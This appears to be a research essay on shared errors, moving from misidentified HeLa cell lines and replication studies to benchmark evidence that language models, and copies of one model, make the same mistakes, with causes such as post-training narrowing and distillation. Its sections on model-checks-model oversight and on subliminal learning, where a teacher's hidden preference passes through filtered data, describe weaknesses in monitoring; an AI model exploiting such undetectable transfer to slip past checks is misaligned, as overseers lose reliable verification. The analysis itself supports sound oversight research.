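Biologists study many diseases in cell lines, which are human or animal cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. HeLa, the first human line that could divide indefinitely, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. A laboratory that thinks it is studying a different tissue may then be studying cervical cancer cells, and so may every laboratory that receives samples of that culture.

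In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler found the same enzyme variant in a set of human cell lines that were thought to be unrelated. The variant was known almost only in people of African descent, such as Lacks, but some of the lines had supposedly come from white donors. Repeating an experiment with cells from the same supplier could not have revealed that the cells were misidentified, because it would have given the same result.

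Unlike the wrong speed of light, this error continued long after its discovery. *The Ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) found more than 30,000 papers that reported work with misidentified cells. Laboratories can now identify a cell line cheaply by DNA profiling, but they have to run the test, and earlier papers stay in the literature for others to cite. The harm varies by study, because the cells' identity matters more in research on a particular cancer than in research on a process common to most cells.

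### Who confirms a claim

These episodes are all known failures, so they can't show how often shared errors occur or whether independent groups do better. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) studies this by comparing 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. It counts a claim as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

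Overall, 55.6 percent of claims replicated, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance. The rate was 60.4 percent for effects that held across different cells, doses and times in the automated experiments, so some failures probably reflect real biological differences. Among these more stable effects, claims with low support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated 19 percent more often than expected by chance, while those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often.

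The researchers then examined 2,493 claims that were each supported by several papers. For each claim, they measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references, and how far a few authors dominated the work. The odds of replication were 0.36 times as high in the most dominated community as in the least dominated one. At that ratio, a claim that would otherwise have a 70 percent chance of replicating would have about a 46 percent chance.

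A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Overlap in authors, methods or references each predicted worse replication on its own. In a combined analysis, centralisation and the amount of support accounted for most of the effect, so it is hard to separate the influence of shared people from that of shared methods in this study.

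Pairs of papers with an author in common also agreed more often. They reported the same direction of effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs with no common author, so disagreement was about ten times as common between separate teams. Some of the extra agreement could be harmless, because a team that repeats its own work is more likely to use the same cells and doses.

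The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned claims to communities at random. Outside teams may prefer to test claims that already look solid, and those would replicate better even if independence had no benefit. Consistent with this, the first papers on claims that later gained strong support replicated 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for claims with low support. The automated experiments also contain errors, and matching the direction of an effect is a fairly easy test to pass.

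Makel, Plucker and Hegarty found a similar pattern in psychology in *Replications in Psychology Research* (2012). They searched the 100 most influential psychology journals back to 1900 and examined 500 articles that used the word "replication". Replications made up only about 1 percent of the literature. They succeeded about 92 percent of the time when they shared an author with the original study, and about 65 percent of the time when they did not. The original authors may know better how to run the experiment, but they also have more reason to hope for success and may leave a failure unpublished.

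### Large replication projects

Large replication projects reduce this selective reporting by choosing the studies in advance and publishing every result. The best known is reported in the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Volunteer teams repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. The average effect was about half its original size.

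A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong, because the repeat can also miss a real effect or differ in some important detail. Many Labs 2 (2018) tested whether such differences matter by running 28 psychology experiments on samples from many countries. About half of the findings replicated. Wikipedia's *Replication crisis* notes that these replicated in most samples, while the others failed with little variation between samples. Differences between the people tested therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the failures.

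Replication was harder to carry out in cancer biology. According to Wikipedia, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology designed 193 experiments, began 87 and completed 50. Such projects measure how often published results fail an outside check, but they don't identify the cause. Chance, small samples and selective publication can all produce a false result even when no shared tool or belief is at fault.

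However, selective publication biases a whole literature in the same direction. Wikipedia cites an early analysis of studies that journals had reviewed without seeing the results. About 61 percent of these studies found no effect, compared with an estimated 5 to 20 percent in earlier research. If journals mostly accept positive results, many honest, separate laboratories can produce a misleading record.

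### What differs for copies of a model

Human scientists' errors are not fully independent either. Even programs that separate teams wrote for Knight and Leveson's software experiment failed together more often than expected by chance. The errors that copies of an AI model share are therefore best compared with those that human groups already share.

In most of the human episodes, scientists shared one faulty component, such as an assumption or a contaminated culture, but other parts of their work differed. Eventually someone without that component got a conflicting result. Copies of a model have more in common, including whatever they use to decide which results look suspicious.

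Copies that work with real instruments would still get conflicting results, but they might all explain them away. Aslakson doubted the accepted speed of light only after checking the equipment and the calculations. A model that has learned the accepted value from thousands of texts might never take that last step. Human scientists are reluctant to take it too, but some are less reluctant than others, and they may have a rival who wants to prove them wrong.

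Physicists partly guard against stopping at the expected answer by hiding their result from themselves during the analysis. Isaac describes how an outsider slightly changed the clock rate in a recent measurement at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, so that the physicists could not tell how close they were to the expected result. Six groups then analysed the data using different statistical techniques, each with a further hidden shift. It should be easy to hide the result from copies of a model too, which would keep all of them from aiming for the expected result. However, this would not correct a mistake that they all make in the analysis.

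In some ways, copies of a model are easier to check than a scientific community. Eklund and colleagues could run 3 million analyses with known answers because they were testing software, and an operator could test a research agent in the same way. If the test revealed a fault, the operator could correct it and rerun earlier work, as long as the data and records still existed. Eklund and colleagues thought researchers probably couldn't redo the problematic fMRI analyses, because so few had archived their data. But updating a model could introduce a new fault into every copy at once.

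Copies of a model can also produce far more apparent confirmation than human scientists can. In Danchev and colleagues' data, only one paper supported 89 percent of claims, and even the best-supported group of claims averaged about seven papers each. Seven papers were moderately good evidence because many came from separate teams. Copies of a model could produce seven in an afternoon, so the number of papers would no longer be a useful guide to how well supported a claim is.

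## How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are tested on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with an answer key, which are similar to the known-answer tests used for brain-imaging software. Most benchmark studies of shared mistakes compare different models rather than copies of one model, so they mainly show how much a second developer's model adds.

### The same wrong answer

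In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. The models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are old by the standards of late 2026.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards matched more often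 than chance.

Having the same developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also matched more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 on Helm. A few pairs were nearly identical for no known reason. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, so comparing their answers would almost never reveal a mistake they shared.

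The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers often try to make some of them tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70 percent of the people who answer incorrectly, and the other two attract 20 and 10 percent. If two test-takers err independently and both answer incorrectly, they will choose the same wrong option 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is most of the way from 33 to 60 percent.

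In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. In two of these, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none", and the models chose a more concrete option. A third was about a document the models had not received, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth depended on a contested legal doctrine. So even when every model fails a question, they don't necessarily share a false belief.

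Traps, where a wrong answer looks attractive, still make agreement between models less valuable. The 15 models were right 75 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (90.5 percent). Research has its own traps, such as a correlation that looks like a cause. If copies of a model all fall for the same trap, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, whatever made the wrong answer attractive. Why they fell for it matters more when choosing a remedy, because a trap that fools every model may fool human reviewers too.

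In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and allowed for traps when calculating the chance rate. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. This correction removes the effect of traps, along with any other mistakes that models in general share, so it can identify pairs that are unusually alike but can't measure how alike models are overall. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose responses to unrelated prompts had less similar text patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest.

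Models might also make the same mistakes because they favour the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a letter preference among 24 models, but it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) rules this out as the main cause for three models that answer questions about images. When two of them were wrong on the same question, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time. A shared letter preference would produce similar agreement even if one model's answers were paired with the other's answers to different questions, but shuffling them this way lowered the rate to 26 to 27 percent.

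### Whether better models are more alike

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of agreement between models called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different answers. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of only its top choice.

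The first step is to find the observed agreement. For each question, this is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one option according to its probabilities:

observed agreement = average over questions of the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

The next step is to work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has m options, then

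expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option. CAPA is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the models achieve:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 80 percent to the right answer on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, their CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often.

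Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models tended to have higher CAPA. This fits what Kim and colleagues found, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used data from the same leaderboard.

The trend may partly reflect which questions good models still miss. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 2 percent of questions. If a model really errs on 40 percent of questions, the faulty key causes only a small share of its recorded errors. But if a model really errs on only 2 percent, the faulty key causes about half of them, and every other excellent model will be marked wrong on the same questions.

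Hard questions can also make models look alike. Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time on the easy half of a test and 50 percent of the time on the hard half. Even if the models err independently on each question, their error correlation over the whole test is 0.19. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds a large effect of difficulty in the Helm and Hugging Face data. When its statistical model gives each question its own difficulty, the correlations between language models shrink considerably, and some become slightly negative.

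This objection is reasonable, but it depends on how one defines difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* infers difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that most models get wrong counts as hard, even if people would find it easy. Adjusting for difficulty could therefore remove the shared blind spots along with the hard questions. The adjustment makes sense for testing whether two particular models share unusual errors. The unadjusted correlation is better for deciding how far to trust agreement between models, unless one can tell in advance which questions are hard. Difficulty also explains why two models fail on the same question, but not why they choose the same wrong answer.

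More capable models tend to make more similar errors, but not always. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks, which is a small sample. One group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other.

Checks of the answer keys suggest that faulty keys account for some shared errors but not most. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models' usable answers all agreed with each other but not with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. The audit treats these questions only as candidates for a faulty key, because the models' errors are correlated. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) urges similar caution when seven runs agree on an answer that differs from the key. Of three questions checked by hand in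 that study, one had independent evidence of a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

### Forecasts and estimates

Scientists often have to estimate a number rather than choose among options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

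The correlation between the three models' errors doesn't prove Spiro's conclusion that they are effectively "a single oracle with noise", because each forecaster's error is the forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both errors are negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

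Spiro points out that earlier research found error correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other questions. Comparing people and models on the same 568 questions would be more informative. The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models' predictions on Metaculus questions were highly correlated, although those of xAI's Grok 4 were less so.

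Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, but also toward the truth. After adjusting for the move toward the truth, Spiro estimated that the crowd's forecast rose by only 0.2 percentage points for every 10 points by which the models' forecast was above it, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

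The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out. It also covered an early period and used forecasts from models that came out later. Metaculus forecasters are an unusual group. Their crowd forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI.

Errors could also have spread from people to models through the models' training text. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average error on each of five topics closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. If models inherit human errors, human reviewers are a less independent check than they seem. But five topics are very few, and the shared outcomes could also explain some of the similarity. If several technology questions happened to resolve "no", the average error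 would have risen for both people and models.

The clearest evidence about copies comes from estimation questions, such as how much water a city uses in a year. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (November 2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 models. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. As in the melting-point example, they separated sampling noise from the question-level error that all copies of a model share. The noise was almost uncorrelated between copies, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, but the question-level error made up about 91 percent of the variance for the typical model. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by only 1.7 percent. If the copies had been unbiased on each question, averaging would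 have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. The effective number of independent sources among the 30 copies was about 1.1.

Different models shared much of their error on each question. They all tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, pulling their answers toward about a million. This could have inflated the correlation between models, much as the outcomes do in forecasting. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency and limited the influence of extreme questions, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but dropping them changed the shared error by only about 5 percent.

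These are small models by current standards. Eleven of them have fewer than 15 billion parameters (weights), and a single run came within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12 to 34 percent of the questions. Leading models would surely be more accurate, but their errors wouldn't necessarily be less alike.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A group of models can help a user only if at least one of them has something useful to contribute. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often none does, using the all-wrong rate β, the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong.

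The all-wrong rate, β, limits the accuracy of any system that chooses among the models' answers, whether by voting or by using a router to send each question to the model that seems best suited to it. When every model is wrong, the system has no right answer to choose, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. If the best single model is right 84 percent of the time and β is 5 percent, even perfect routing would add only 11 percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to a system that combines partial work from several models into a new answer.

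The error correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine β. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. Any two models are then both wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows three ways this can happen.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
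| Exactly two wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three wrong (β) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Highest possible accuracy (1 − β) | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 25% | 50% | 75% |

In case B, all three models err independently. In case A, either no model errs or exactly two do, and in case C, either one model errs or all three do. Someone who measured only pairs would find zero correlation in every case. Majority voting does best in case C, even though it has the highest all-wrong rate, because whenever the models aren't all wrong, only one errs and the other two outvote it. So β limits what a group can achieve but doesn't predict how well a vote will do.

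In June 2026, Chen measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 developers, from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models. On 330 mathematics problems that called for a written answer, the best model was right 83.6 percent of the time. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems, so β was 0.052. A standard statistical model fitted to the error correlations of all the pairs predicted a β of 0.023, or about eight problems. The gap between the measured and predicted values was larger for larger groups of models, so pairwise correlations are especially misleading about large groups.

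The estimate of β is based on only 17 problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. Some of the 17 could have wrong answer keys, which would make every correct model look wrong. Chen also left out model versions built to reason at length before they answer, which would probably have solved some of these problems. The result is therefore better evidence that pairwise correlations can miss joint failures than that current AI can't solve 5 percent of such problems.

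The format of the questions also had a large effect. On each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Guessing makes this result more likely, because if 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions, a β of 0.127. On the same 79 questions in multiple-choice form, β was about zero.

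A panel of five AI models graded the written answers. β was 0.038 if one judge's approval was enough and 0.241 if all five had to approve. Even the lower figure is above zero, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models all fail together in research, where nobody supplies the answer options.

### How much a second model helps

A low error correlation doesn't guarantee that two models share few mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a paper from November, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They call it false agreement when both accept a claim that is false. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their error correlation is ρ, then

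false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of false claims that two models both accept is the overlap expected by chance plus the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose two weak models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Then 7.2 percent of false claims are accepted by both. For two stronger models that each accept 5 percent, with an error correlation of 0.6, the figure is only 3.1 percent. The stronger models' errors are much more correlated, but the two models accept fewer than half as many of the same false claims.

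As models improve, the answers they agree on can be correct more often overall, even while their remaining errors become more alike. A second model would then catch a smaller share of those errors.

Several studies compare closely related models with more distant ones. One, *Hidden Clones* (2026), tests 17 models on questions about images and finds that together they carry about as much information as three independent voters. The error correlations in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies measure errors differently.

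| Study and type of question | Closer comparison | ρ | More distant comparison | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, estimates | Copies of one model | 0.91 | Different models | 0.59 |
| Chen, hard multiple-choice questions | Copies of one model | 0.80 | Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | Same model family | 0.67 | Different families | 0.53 |
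| Chen, mixed questions | Same model family | 0.53 | Different families | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | Same model family | 0.36 | Different families | 0.26 |

In both studies that measured the effect, replacing a copy with a different model substantially reduced shared mistakes. Choosing that model from another family made a smaller difference, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect. In the Colombian law test, the models that answered most alike were usually those of similar ability, and Claude Opus's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet's.

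Even a clear drop in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of claims using probes, small classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a user would gain more from testing particular pairs than from choosing another developer.

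Faulty labels are unlikely to explain these shared errors. On one of the five sets, which consists of simple, carefully checked statements such as comparisons of two numbers, the models' own true-or-false answers still had an error correlation of 0.28.

All these measurements need an answer key, which a researcher working on an open question doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore used contradictions to detect shared errors. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

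On three of the sets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false agreements. It missed the rest mostly because at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When both models do this, their answers are consistent, so a contradiction check can't distinguish them from two correct answers.

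## Why models come to share blind spots

Measuring shared mistakes doesn't show what causes them. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as reasons why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar forecasting errors, but could not separate these causes. Other researchers have studied single stages of a model's development, usually in small models whose training they can inspect or control. Their work gives stronger evidence that a cause exists than of how much it matters in leading models.

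### What the published record leaves out

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Much of what it learns about science comes from published literature. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this literature is a filtered record, because journals mostly publish successes and papers rarely describe the abandoned attempts behind a result. Papers also omit tacit knowledge, the practical skill that researchers use but seldom write down. In research on solid battery materials, this includes knowing which published recipes tend to produce impurities and which materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped.

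A chemistry study shows that unpublished failures contain useful information. Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College makes new crystalline compounds. Norquist told the college that a paper reporting five reactions might have a hundred behind it. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) collected these unpublished "dark reactions" from the laboratory's notebooks and used them, together with the successes, to train a model that predicts whether a reaction will work. According to ChemistryViews, when they tried new ingredients, the reactions the model recommended succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for those chosen by experienced chemists.

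This comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the model may have beaten the chemists for other reasons. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, came closer to isolating the effect of failures. They started with a language model trained on reactions from US patents and tried to improve its predictions in a narrow area of chemistry. With 22 successful reactions to learn from, ordinary training left its accuracy at 55 percent, while a method that also used 748 failed reactions reached 59 percent. With 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone reached 68 percent, while the method that used failures reached 63 percent. On a second data set, from real laboratory screening, using failures gave a small gain whether successes were scarce or plentiful.

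Unreported failures probably do the most harm where the literature reports few successes, as is often true in new areas of research. Chemists add to the gap in the literature by favouring familiar conditions and reagents that are easy to buy, as *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* points out.

Human scientists read the same filtered literature, but each laboratory also remembers its own failures, so laboratories avoid different dead ends. Models trained on the published record have none of these memories. A research agent can't fill the gap by searching the literature, because it can only find what somebody published. Comparing several models may not expose the gap either. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard ways of estimating a prediction's uncertainty, including the use of several models, can't detect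 when missing training examples make the prediction unreliable.

The lack of failures in the scientific record is well established, but its effect on language models' shared mistakes is mostly inferred. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models working on simulated discoveries could extend known results but failed to detect anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. They attribute this to the lack of failures in the training text, but weak reasoning could also explain it.

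### How post-training narrows the answers

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text in many ways. Post-training makes some of those continuations much more likely. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers instead.

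Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even when it rewards only correct ones. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with algebra in six attempts out of ten and with a diagram in one. Training then rewards algebra six times as often as diagrams. The model uses algebra more, so algebra receives an even larger share of the rewards in the next round. Eventually the model may almost stop using diagrams, even though they also produced correct answers.

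In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. But RLHF made no clear difference to how often the summaries contradicted each other, and early tests on instruction following found no meaningful loss of diversity.

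Bisht and colleagues cite this study as evidence that post-training pulls answers toward the consensus of the people who rate them. The study doesn't show this, because Kirk and colleagues measured how varied the summaries were, not whether they had moved closer to the raters' beliefs.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the loss of diversity through each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, a model family whose developer released the intermediate versions. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and the Instruct version on a wider range of sources. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

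| Stage | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from imitating example answers, not from reinforcement learning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of its diversity, although they were much less accurate. Think may have lost so much in the first stage because it had only two teachers. However, Think and Instruct were not separate experiments, because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model. Both are also small by current standards.

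Some of this loss of diversity is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, about 60 percent of the drop remained on mathematics problems, but less than 10 percent on one coding test.

Narrower answers also make voting less useful, because post-training can turn sampling noise into systematic error. Two versions of Olmo 3 each solved about 49 percent of the algebra problems in one test. A majority vote among 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the version whose correct answers were more varied, but only 7 for the other. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. This happened to the base model too, so post-training can't be the only cause.

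For models trained to reason through mathematics problems, a common test of narrowing is whether they can solve a problem at least once in many attempts. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why training can make the result worse. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can hardly increase what the model can solve, but it keeps concentrating the model on the methods it already uses most.

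Chen and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on the same set of problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, its accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. If 256 copies each tried a problem once, they would therefore solve fewer of the problems between them after the twentieth pass than after the fifth.

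Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do new things, although earlier researchers had taken this kind of decline as evidence that it can't. During training, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, though a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model could solve more of the difficult problems than before training. The narrowing therefore depends partly on which problems the developer keeps training on.

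There is good evidence that post-training makes copies of one model more alike. It is less clear that it makes different developers' models more alike, since each model could narrow in a different way. They are more likely to narrow in the same way if their developers use similar examples, hire raters with similar tastes or train on answers from the same models.

### What models inherit from other models

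In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher writes or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. If the teacher's worked solutions contain a wrong formula, the student may learn it too.

Distillation can give models from different developers a common ancestor. Olmo 3's Think version had two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which come from two other developers. Its Instruct version was trained partly on answers from several of OpenAI's GPT models. A laboratory that uses Olmo 3 to check a GPT model's work may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects from a different developer's model.

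A student model may inherit its teacher's blind spots even when visible errors are removed from the teacher's text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any references to the animal. A student trained on the filtered sequences still acquired the preference, an effect Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning.

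Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to share a base model. The teacher's preference comes from a change to the base model's weights, and that change also slightly affects the numbers the teacher writes. If the student starts with the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction and so give it the preference too. With different starting weights, imitating the numbers need not have this effect, and the researchers found no transfer between such models.

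Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model makes a large difference but isn't necessary. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and trained control students on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student and, for those runs, the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal.

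| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
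| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at about the same frequencies. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A reader checking individual sequences would not notice such a signal.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. The animal preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher gave words related to the animal a higher probability even when the text never mentioned the animal. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training comparison.

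These experiments are only weak evidence about shared mistakes in science. They mostly concern preferences for certain animals, in models far smaller than the ones scientists use. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. But the experiments show that a developer can't be sure a student is independent of its teacher just because the training text looks clean.

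### When models learn from model-written text

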